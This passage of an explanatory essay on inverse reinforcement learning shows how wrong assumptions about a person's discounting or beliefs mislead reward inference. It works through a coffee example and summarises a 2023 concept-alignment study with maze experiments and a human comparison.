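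Even when everyone accepts a planner in outline, an observer can get its details wrong. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a completely correct model of how wants lead to behavior, since such a model would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Most IRL methods assume that people discount each step of delay at the same rate and are indifferent to risk, and neither assumption is generally true. Some researchers have built models with more realistic discounting and attitudes to risk. Lawrence Chan and colleagues confirmed in 2021 that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate one can reduce them.

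Skalse and Abate work out exactly how a person's behavior can differ from each standard model without leading to faulty conclusions. The kind of mistake matters as well as its size. Assuming the wrong noise level, for example, only rescales the inferred rewards, so every option keeps its rank.

A mistake about patience is more serious. Suppose the woman at the corner is equally likely to stop at the kiosk, where coffee is worth 3 to her, or to walk on to the café, which is open four days in five. If her true discount factor is 0.8, the café's coffee is worth 3/(0.8 × 0.8), or about 4.7. An observer who assumes 0.9 will get 3/(0.9 × 0.8), or about 4.2. If a cup of tea is worth 4.4 to her and the observer can hand her either the tea or the café's coffee at once, he will choose the tea, though she would prefer the coffee. However small his mistake about the discount factor, some drink's value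 could fall between the coffee's true value and his estimate.

So a richer model of human minds excludes the degenerate pairs and usually brings the estimate closer, but the observer still can't check the model from behavior alone.

### What Alice didn't notice

Observers sometimes mistake a person's preferences because the person sees the situation differently. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She could reach the bakery by cutting through a building, but she doesn't realize the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the shortcut will conclude that she prefers fast food.

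They propose inferring Alice's picture of the environment together with her reward function. If ζ is the path she takes, R a reward function and T̃ a possible picture of where actions lead, then

P(R, T̃ | ζ) is proportional to P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with those wants and that picture would take the path. The second is how plausible the combination was beforehand.

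They also give a limit on how much reward the observer's policy can lose by ignoring the difference. The limit is γd/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and rewards are no larger than 1 in size. For each action, the gaps between the true probabilities of its outcomes and the probabilities Alice assigns them are added up, and d is the largest total. If Alice's largest error for any action is to misplace 5 percentage points of probability, d is 0.1. With γ at 0.9, the loss could be as much as 9, when no policy can earn more than 10. This is a worst case, but it shows that a small misunderstanding can lead to a large loss over many steps.

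To test the method, Rane and colleagues used three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some squares that looked like part of an obstacle were really openings, called notches. One simulated walker preferred pink but didn't know about the notches, so it reached pink in only one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. A program that inferred only rewards was confident that the walker preferred yellow. The program that also considered whether the walker understood notches inferred, correctly, that it preferred pink.

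They then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the difficult case, 70 percent correctly answered that the walker preferred pink, and in the other three cases 98 or 99 percent were right. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint program's and 0.76 with the reward-only program's, though each correlation is based on only four cases.

Additional behavior, in the maze where pink was reachable without notches, removed this ambiguity, but only because the planner was fixed. The program assumed that walkers mostly head for what they want, and it had to consider only whether they understood notches. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features that a person might overlook. The instructions also told the human participants that each walker would always pick the preferred color if it seemed accessible, and that some walkers might not notice the notches.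 The experiment therefore shows how well people reason from an assumption about how wants lead to actions, but it doesn't test whether they would have made that assumption themselves.
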